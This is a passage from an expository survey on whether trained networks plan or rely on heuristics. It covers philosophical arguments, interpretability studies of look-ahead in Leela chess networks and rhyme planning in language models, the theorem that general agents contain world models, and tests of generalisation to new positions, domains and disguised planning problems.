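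One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Even a robot mouse whose senses gave one of only four readings each second would need about 10^2167 entries to cover an hour. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) supports this reply and cites an earlier paper by the same author, *There can be no Turing-Test-passing memorizing machines*.

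Block answers that he needs only a logically possible machine, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right as an objection to a definition, but behaviour can still be evidence. Since no real mouse can run on such a table, one that copes with enough different situations must be using a method that needs fewer resources. That method might still not be planning, as the Blocksworld policies that need no search illustrate. The behaviourist also cannot simply add to the definition a requirement that the system respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources it uses. Block points out that this is a condition on inner processing, so adding it concedes his point.

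Block has a similar reply if the behaviourist objects that the table runs out after an hour. People run out too, because they die and their memories are finite. To say how long a person could go on with unlimited memory, one has to describe the mechanisms of the mind.

A different reply is that the foresight lies in whatever process filled the table. Block largely agrees, and Kenton and colleagues would also look to the creation process. The programmers of the robot mouse chose each movement because of where it would lead. But not every designed machine merely records its designers' intelligence. A machine that learned and solved problems for itself could deserve credit for its solutions, whereas if Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against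 the other, so the brilliance of his games comes from the grandmasters.

Trained networks fall somewhere between the copyist and the independent player. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's evaluations, and it solved thousands of puzzles whose positions were not in its training data. It can't have been repeating stored answers to them, though it may have been relying on patterns that only Stockfish's searches had made available.

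Looking to the creation process fails if the table comes into existence by pure chance, a case Block mentions. There would then be no foresight, past or present, but the robot mouse would still find its cheese. A strict dispositionalist has to say that it is as goal-directed as any other mouse. That answer is good enough for anyone who needs to predict the robot or keep it from the cheese. It is much less convincing as an account of foresight, which ordinarily implies that some representation of the outcome helped to produce the act.

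### Why a planner cannot plan everything

Block used his machine to argue against inferring thought from behaviour alone. Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher who treated many mental terms as names for dispositions, attacked the opposite mistake, the belief that an act is intelligent only if thinking came before it. He gave a regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Planning can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed intelligent planning beforehand, that planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on, and nobody could ever begin. Since people do act intelligently, some intelligent acts, including some acts of planning, must happen without a plan.

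The regress alone leaves open whether the unplanned part is a learned heuristic or a fixed rule. The mouse choosing between two squares can follow a fixed rule to consider both, predict the result of each, and take the better one. This stops working as the problem grows, because 20 junctions with three exits each would give the mouse about 3.5 billion routes to compare. It would have to consider only some of them, judge unfinished routes by how promising they looked, and decide when to stop. It can't make all of these judgements by planning, because that planning would require the same judgements.

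Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald tried to make such judgements rational in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about whether and how to reason. They treated a step of computation as an action with a value of its own:

value of computing = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − value of the action that looks best now − cost of the time

Suppose the mouse estimates that the right-hand route is worth 0.7. The left-hand route is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.9, and a moment's thought would reveal which. If the answer is 0.9, the mouse switches and gains 0.2, and otherwise it gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.1, so the mouse should think if the delay reduces the reward by 0.05 and act at once if it reduces the reward by 0.15.

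But the mouse needed the figures 0.3 and 0.9, and their probabilities, before it did the thinking. Working out the value of a computation also takes time, so the system must decide whether to do that too, and the regress starts again. Russell and Wefald stopped it with approximations. They considered one step of computation at a time and assumed that the system would act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation, but it can end deliberation too early, for example when two steps together would change the decision but neither would alone.

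Research on people supports the same picture. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people seem to save effort in all the ways the mouse would have to. They abandon unpromising branches early. In a fast game of tracing a rewarding path through moving disks, participants looked fewer steps ahead or recalculated less often, rather than make their calculations less precise. One theory, plan-until-habit, holds that people simulate a few steps and then use values learned from experience to judge the position they have reached. It reproduces both the effect of time pressure on how deeply people plan and the gradual shift from deliberate to habitual behaviour during training.

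Expertise seems to improve both the search and the judgements that guide it. In a variant of tic-tac-toe where players need four in a row, the best current model of human play scores positions by their visible patterns and extends the most promising lines. When fitted to real players, the model implies that experts plan more deeply than novices and overlook fewer patterns. A study of 12.5 million online chess games found that players spend more time on positions where further calculation would help, and that stronger players do this more. Players must therefore have some sense of where calculation will help before they do it. Kuperwajs and colleagues caution that nobody can observe planning directly, so researchers mostly infer it by fitting models to people's choices, and that there is still no step-by-step theory of how humans plan in chess.

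Planning must depend on heuristics to some extent because some steps have to be unplanned, and in practice large problems take too much computation to solve without them. This doesn't make planning just another heuristic. Suppose two mice on the ice have learned the same values for the end squares, 0.9 for the right and 0.1 for the left. One habitually chooses the side with the higher value. The other combines the values with what it knows about the ice to predict where each choice would take it. On ordinary ice, both choose right. When the ice starts to send them the wrong way three times in four, and both can see that it has changed, the mouse that predicts chooses left and has a 70% chance of getting the cheese. The other keeps choosing right, with a 30% chance, until experience changes its habit. But if someone has secretly moved the cheese, the learned values are wrong for both mice,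 and predicting where it will slide doesn't help the mouse that plans.

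## What has been found inside networks

Researchers may be able to tell whether a trained network predicts the results of its actions without changing its environment, because they can read and alter every number it computes. They mostly use three methods. *Probing*, which researchers used to read the plans of Sokoban-playing networks, can show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. *Activation patching* means running the network on two slightly different inputs, copying part of the activity from one run into the other, and seeing how the output changes. *Ablation* means switching off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and seeing what gets worse.

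Chess and language are harder cases than Sokoban, and researchers disagree more about what they have found there.

### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied one of Leela's networks without the engine's tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about each one. In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives mate on h4. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook's mate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it stores about h4.

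Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple heuristics would probably fail. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept those that Leela's network solved but a weaker network could not. Further filtering left about 22,500. For patching, they made small changes to each position, such as adding a piece, and selected changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the weaker network's.

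Patching the square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

The researchers also traced how this information travels. Attention heads are components that pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passed it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant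 piece from passing information from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. This is what one would expect if the network works out what a piece could do after it has moved.

A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The accuracy was high partly because every puzzle used had one clearly best line, which the network had found. These puzzles make up only 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner has said that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. The experiments also follow a single line of play, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of a search that compares lines.

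### Look-ahead or long patterns?

In a reply to Jenner's post about the work, which shares the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a critic argued that the network might only have learned patterns that span several moves. It could have learned from many examples that the knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, and that it fails when a black bishop can drop back to block the check. Such a pattern also depends on h4, so patching that square would hurt the network's performance whether it looks ahead or relies on patterns. The critic expected the difference to appear in unfamiliar positions, where a network that goes through the moves should account for a blocking bishop even if no training game contained that defence, while one that relies on patterns should not.

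The critic later tested Leela's network on composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and usually have surprising solutions. From nearly 194,000 problems, the critic kept 1,895 that had standard rules and exactly one winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them, and overall it did somewhat better on longer mates than on shorter ones. Its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved and 30% on those it missed, whatever their length. When White was far behind in material, the prediction fell to nearly zero even if the network had picked the winning move, whereas a human who had seen the mate would have been sure of winning.

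The result about length is weaker than it looks. The critic scored only the first move, so a longer solution gave the network no extra chances to make a mistake. The critic also points out that a short mate gives its composer fewer moves in which to fit something surprising, so the first move is probably stranger. On the ordinary puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues used, longer mates were harder for a newer Leela network, even after accounting for the extra moves. The low confidence is harder to dismiss. If the network had followed these lines to mate, its prediction of the result should have partly reflected that.

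Jenner answered that the problems may be so hard that the network often picks the right first move because it looks natural, without seeing why it works. He had tried to exclude such cases from his dataset by removing puzzles that the weaker network solved. But he thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and guessed that most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns.

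They disagreed more about whether Leela has to be classed as either pattern recognition or search. Jenner imagines a range from a lookup table to a tree search without any heuristics. In increasingly general versions, a network might recognise the blocked rook mate only on h4, anywhere on the h-file, or on any file, or recognise blocked mates by any piece. Jenner said he did not know what it would mean to put Leela on one side of this range. The critic replied that the argument does not depend on a sharp boundary, only on some clear cases of pattern recognition that would produce the same experimental results. This is a fair objection to the patching of single squares, but it is weaker against the heads that follow piece movements, because the network uses those same heads in many different positions.

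*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network for information about later moves. Probes found some information about the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, but their accuracy was low. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It responded most strongly when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else, whether this happened at the start of a line or later. This suggests the network can reuse the mechanism at different depths. But no single head mattered much in three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's first move, so the mechanism is not fully general.

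Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. He selected 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the square of one line's third move often made the network favour the first move of the other line. This suggests that the network represents parts of both lines. However, its probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move strengthens others. The result could therefore occur without the network comparing where the two lines end. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

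### Solutions that the network overrides

A network can also look ahead and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues asked which move the network studied by Jenner would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They adapted the logit lens, which sends the activity at an intermediate layer directly to the output stage, skipping the later layers. In a tournament between these shortened versions, ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1670 just before the last layer, and the full network reached 2268.

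In many puzzles, though, an intermediate layer picked the winning move but the full network picked another. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*, and with the same filters that Jenner and colleagues had used, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. So the network could usually finish these combinations once the first move had been played for it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in almost half. In 68.3%, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

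With so many layers to choose from, one of them might hit on the right move by luck. But 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last layer's attention heads had done their work, so most of the change happens in the feed-forward step that follows, which is the last step before the output stage. The researchers then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern:

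| Experiment | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Patch the third move's square | Unusually large effect in the middle to late layers, as in solved puzzles |
| Cut the one connection from the third move's square to the first's | Log odds of the correct move fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Compare that cut with cutting the head's other 4,095 connections | The single cut has the larger effect in 61.6% of puzzles |
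| Probe for the third move | Up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles |

They also looked at forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so in at least those cases the intermediate solution depended on information about a later move.

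In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a better chance of winning after the discarded correct move than after the move the network chose. To make this comparison, the researchers had to run the network again on each resulting position, which amounts to a search one move deep. The result therefore doesn't show that the policy had this information when it chose its move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the overrides. They described the moves each layer favoured using measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to safety. To test their suspicion, they used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate a change to the network's activity that would make it put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. Applying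 this change just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention led the network to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped far less. This is good evidence that caution suppresses winning moves. But with the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the intervention must do more than let through solutions that earlier layers had already found. Puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often, and a network that attacks more will find some of those sacrifices even if it looks no further ahead.

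When the researchers ran the network's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its tries on average. Training the network to imitate this search would therefore have favoured the solution over a cautious move if these positions had come up, though they most likely never did. A cautious habit that works in ordinary games seems to carry over to rare positions where it is wrong. The network's rating is still about 600 points higher with the last layer than without it.

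In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". In one position White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects that pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network had given too much weight to defence.

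Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's two favourite moves across many positions. Of all the features in the two sets, on average only 7% appeared in both, and less than 2% did when the network was confident. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. It fits Cruz's evidence of two lines, but it would also fit a separate collection of heuristics for each move. Part of the separation comes from the network's design, because the output stage scores each move from the activity on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches.

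### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming couplets can be used to study whether they prepare for a later token, because the rhyme largely determines how the second line ends but leaves the earlier words open. According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first studied this in 2025, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers found activity at the end of the first line that seemed to represent "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. When they suppressed it, the model more often ended with another rhyme, such as "habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, with the model writing of "a powerful habit" instead of making a comparison with an animal, so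 the planned word had affected the words leading up to it.

Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, which outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a planned rhyme, they took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with one word, subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with another, and added a multiple of the difference at the same point in a new couplet. After a line ending in "brick", one model normally wrote "every trick", but with this change it wrote "sun and rain". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

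The researchers also checked whether the rest of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line, which set the rhyme, and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. In a separate test, pushing a model toward the answer "heart" instead of "eye" made it write "a" more often than "an" before the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that all of these models plan implicitly, though the small ones do so more weakly.

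Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition and reach a more limited conclusion. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a specific later word or concept and to write a context that suits that word or concept. Showing that a probe can predict a later token is not enough, because a probe could easily predict what comes later in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, even though writing that sequence takes no planning.

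In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3 models phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and it had features representing "accountant" before it wrote the article. Ablating such features made the models worse at producing "an" but hardly affected "a". This may be because "a" is the default, so a model can get "a biologist" right without planning. The same model may therefore plan ahead in some sentences and rely on a learned default in others.

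When Hanna and Ameisen blocked all indirect effects, the feature for "accountant" raised the probability of "an" much less. Other features must therefore have been involved, so the effect isn't just a direct link between two words that often occur together. When writing couplets, the Qwen3 models often chose a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom used it to shape the words leading up to it.

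Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined where 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families keep information about a coming rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme well, even though the rhyme was about eight tokens away on average. In ordinary text, probes predicted tokens that far ahead no better than word frequencies did.

Ma and Rui then patched the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In all 13 other models it changed almost nothing. Patching the last word of the first line usually did change their rhymes, so these models seem to go back to that word when they produce the rhyme. The line break may contain information about the rhyme only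 because the model has just read the rhyming word. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% figure is uncertain (the reported interval is 48% to 78%), but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others is clear.

### Why the verdicts differ

These studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. All three tested Qwen3 models on couplets, but they looked for different things:

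| What counts as evidence of planning | Study | Result for Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the coming rhyme at the line break | Ma and Rui | Yes, in the largest model |
| Changing activity at the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it | Maar and colleagues | Yes |
| A representation of the coming word shapes the words before it | Hanna and Ameisen | Seldom |
| Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Ma and Rui | No |

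The first test is too weak, since a model may never use the information a probe can read. A model could also plan and still fail the last test. A person can plan a rhyme without settling on it at the line break, and a model might store its plan elsewhere or work it out again at each word. Patching one place can also fail if the same information reaches later words by another route.

The second test is ambiguous for a different reason. For most models, Maar and colleagues had to make their change at the last word of the first line. That word sets the rhyme, so changing its activity may alter the model's representation of what it has read rather than a plan. The effect on the words in between suggests that the model prepares for a type of ending, but not necessarily for a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen's criterion comes closest to planning as defined here, and "an accountant" is their clearest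 case because the prompt doesn't contain the planned word. But in that case the model plans only one word ahead. A better test would use a planned word that is absent from the prompt and several words away, and would patch every place that might represent it.

### What would decide more

A network can use both planning and heuristics in the same decision, as it does in the forgotten chess puzzles. In one mate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8% and played something else. Cutting the look-ahead connection lowered this to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the winning move even though a cautious heuristic outweighed it. The network had some foresight, since it had partly worked out the mate, but that wasn't why it chose the move it played. Researchers therefore can't assume that a planning mechanism controls what the network does when they find one, or that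 the mechanism is missing when the network plays a bad move.

Inspection can still measure how much a particular choice depends on information about later moves. It is much less useful for determining whether that information comes from a general procedure or a large stock of patterns, because both would use the same squares. To distinguish them, researchers would have to control the network's training examples. Jenner's critic suggested training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, while removing one kind of mate from the examples for the second task. The network would still learn to play the right moves. If it looks ahead, it should be able to follow those moves to the mate and predict it, but if it relies on patterns, it should fail to predict the mate.

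Jenner expected a network to pass this test if the missing kind of mate was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as every mate on the back rank. He also thought success more likely if the two tasks shared most of their computation. A single result would therefore settle little. Researchers could learn more by training several networks, removing a broader class of mates from each successive training set, and seeing where the predictions begin to fail. They could then cut the look-ahead connections in the networks that succeed. If those networks could no longer predict unfamiliar mates but still predicted most familiar ones, that would be strong evidence that they recognise familiar mates by pattern and work out new ones by looking ahead.

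## How far the competence carries to new goals and problems

Leaving a class of mates out of a network's training and then testing the network on them is a way to measure generality. Many people who ask whether a system planned really want to know whether it will cope with something new, so generality is a natural candidate to replace the old contrast. Wentworth even made it part of his definition of search. Researchers can also measure it from outside, without first working out what happens inside the network. But "new" can mean at least five things:

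| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A chess position with the pieces in unfamiliar places |
| Size | Stacking 400 blocks after training on 30 |
| Goal | Reaching a given speed after training to reach positions |
| Rules | A floor that turns icy, so that steps no longer go where they used to |
| Domain | Delivering packages after training on stacking blocks |

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Blocksworld policy of Aichmüller and colleagues solved every test problem, including some with more than ten times as many blocks as it had trained on. However, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026), in *GADAR*, point out that policies of this kind have the vocabulary of one domain built into the network. They therefore can't run in another domain.

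### What competence at many goals requires

The best theoretical result on generality concerns new goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that does well enough at many goals in one environment must have learned how that environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and some way to get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, receives its goal as an input, and chooses its actions deterministically.

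A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent may fall short of the best possible performance, but only by a limited amount. For every goal of depth n or less,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

where δ is the largest share of the achievable success that the agent may lose. Now let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate q of p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

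|q − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If p is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and 0.020 for depth 1,001. Even if the agent loses 90% of the achievable success, the error at depth 1,001 is at most 0.061.

The mouse on the icy floor can illustrate the proof. Suppose that a step right from the middle square takes it to the right-hand square with probability 0.75, and that the experimenters want to recover this figure from its choices. They give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

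- step left first, and then reach the right-hand square in at most r of 20 attempts from the middle
- step right first, and then reach it in more than r of 20 attempts.

The first step only commits the mouse to one option and doesn't count as an attempt. If r is 14, the mouse has a 62% chance of more than 14 successes, so it should step right. If r is 15, it has only a 41% chance of more than 15, so it should step left. The experimenters raise r from zero and note the value at which the first step changes, without having to watch the 20 attempts. If the mouse always picks the better option, a change at 15 means that p is between about 0.72 and 0.77. If the experimenters repeat this for every state, action and outcome, they recover a complete model of the environment.

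A less reliable mouse may choose the worse option when the two are close. With δ at 0.35, for example, it could change at 16 instead of 15. More attempts make up for this, because the two options are then close over a smaller range of r relative to the total.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that are competent only at immediate goals. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal about the next state, nobody can narrow down any transition probability from its choices. To reach the right-hand square on its next move, the mouse needs to know only that stepping right works better than stepping left.

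Broad competence at longer goals therefore requires predictive knowledge, but the agent need not search when it acts, or even use that knowledge to predict anything. A lookup table like Block's, with the best first step for every goal, would satisfy the theorem, and the experimenters could extract the model from it. A real network might use some compact rule instead. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

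The theorem also doesn't cover environments whose rules change. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose two warning lights always come on together because one switches on the other. An agent can predict both without knowing which light controls which, but it needs that knowledge to predict which one will still come on if someone cuts the wire between them.

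### Criticisms and extensions of the theorem

The goals in the proof are long, but they don't require long plans. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the agent only has to think about its first choice. After that it can move at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually make all its attempts. Depth in the theorem therefore measures how finely the agent can compare two probabilities rather than how far ahead it can plan. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

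Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a fair coin has at least half the best possible chance of meeting the goal, yet its choices may reveal nothing. Another extension uses much simpler goals. Suppose the mouse prefers betting on four successes in a row to betting on one failure, but prefers betting on one failure to betting on five successes in a row. If it always chooses the better bet, these two preferences alone place p between 0.724 and 0.755.

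A further extension covers environments that the agent observes only in part, but it holds only if the goals refer to the environment's real state, so an agent might achieve its goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent performs equally well across goals. However low a standard one sets, any suboptimal policy that looks only at the current state and the goal falls below it on some sufficiently deep goal. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. When δ is small, their error bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, though, so it can be used to check what an agent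 knows but not to learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

This objection limits how often the theorem applies but doesn't refute it, since the theorem sets a maximum depth and its proof uses only n of the goals. The result may hold approximately even when the assumption fails. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

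An agent's learned expectations can also contain far more information about its environment than its behaviour suggests. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn how much future reward to expect from each action, for each of several goals, without learning an explicit model. The method looks for the model of the environment that best fits those expectations. One goal may not be enough to identify it. If the mouse only cares about cheese, two squares equally far from the cheese have the same value, so its expectations don't reveal which of the two an action leads to. A second goal often distinguishes them.

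For a simulated robot arm trained on four position goals, this method recovered an accurate model. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside that model to reach particular speeds of rotation, and it came close to optimal. So the original agent contained enough information for goals it had never trained on, but turning that information into behaviour took further training. Predictive knowledge is necessary for broad competence in Richens and colleagues' sense, but it isn't enough. An agent that is optimal for a single reward may contain much less information, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) provides a way to calculate the amount.

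### Chess in unfamiliar positions

In chess, researchers can test knowledge of the rules separately from good strategy. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move, using positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected. Before training, they removed every position that had more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three queens, or in which one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They also let the network choose illegal moves so they could count how often it did.

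| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move clearly carried over to strange boards. The column for Stockfish's choice is harder to interpret, because in a position with many good moves the network can disagree with Stockfish and still play well. Puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have only one good move. The network fully solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, so its tactics also carried over well.

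The network did less well in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of a search engine. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order but the aim is still checkmate. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Against people and programs on Lichess, however, its rating in Chess960 (1571) was about the same as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffled positions also hurt human opponents, who rely on memorized openings, but don't affect an engine that searches for each move.

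The Horde result is weaker evidence against the network than it looks. The network's only input was the position, which didn't specify that Black had to capture pawns instead of giving mate. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, so the researchers used a version with the variant's rules built in. Search let Stockfish handle different starting positions, but somebody still had to supply the new goal. The network was also fairly weak, with a Lichess rating far below that of Ruoss and colleagues' best network, so a stronger one might adapt better.

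### One policy for many domains

Mangannavar and colleagues wanted a policy that could act in an unfamiliar planning domain without searching for a plan. Their system, GADAR, receives a description of the domain, the current state and the goal. It ignores names and represents each action by its role, such as which facts the action requires and which it changes. It therefore represents picking up a ball and dropping it elsewhere in much the same way as letting a passenger into a lift and out again.

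Each GADAR policy was trained on seven of eight domains, with a different one left out each time. On larger problems from the training domains, GADAR solved 58.3% on average, while separate policies trained on one domain each solved 59.3%. Sharing one network among seven domains therefore lowered the average by only one percentage point, but the effect varied widely by domain. Sharing raised the score from 54% to 81% in one domain and lowered it from 85% to 48% in another. Both averages are fairly low, since earlier policies designed for single domains had solved 92.5% of a similar set of problems.

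The results for the domains left out of training matter more here:

| Policy | Domains in training | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Names built into the network | 58.9% | 0% |
| Roles, without links between actions | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| GADAR | 58.3% | 22.6% |
| Random choice among possible actions | not reported | 3.3% |

The version with built-in names and GADAR have almost the same coverage of the training domains, but only GADAR solves any problems in unseen domains. A high average over many domains is therefore weak evidence of generality. However, the first network's zero coverage of unseen domains is little evidence of what it had learned about planning, because it had no way to represent unfamiliar names. Fewer than 1% of the actions it ranked highest in those domains were possible.

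GADAR outperforms the version without links mostly because of information that the researchers' program adds to the input. The program marks which actions produce what other actions need, and uses a small breadth-first search over types of action to count how many such links separate each action from the goal. GADAR doesn't search for a plan, but ordinary code partly works out how actions relate to the goal before the network chooses.

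Transfer also ranged from 68% in a domain about visiting squares on a grid to 4% in one about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure, so a policy that ignores names may not be able to tell them apart. This would also explain why GADAR solved only 2.7% of the delivery problems when it had trained on that domain.

### Planning problems in disguise

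Many standard planning problems appear in language models' training data, so a correct plan may come from memory. Researchers check this by replacing the names of actions and objects with uninformative ones. Renaming doesn't change the solutions, and a conventional planner does equally well on both versions.

Earlier language models failed almost completely at disguised problems. Many of those tests used PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 fresh problems from eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Its updated results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

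| System | Ordinary names, solved of 360 | Random names, solved of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planner that searches | 234 | 234 |

Recall of familiar wording can't explain most of Gemini's score. But random names don't hide a problem's structure, and Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, from their rules alone. With the random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, 97 instead of 104 in the domains it recognised and 134 instead of 141 in the rest. If its score depended mainly on recognising the domains, the drop should have been larger in the four it didn't regularly recognise.

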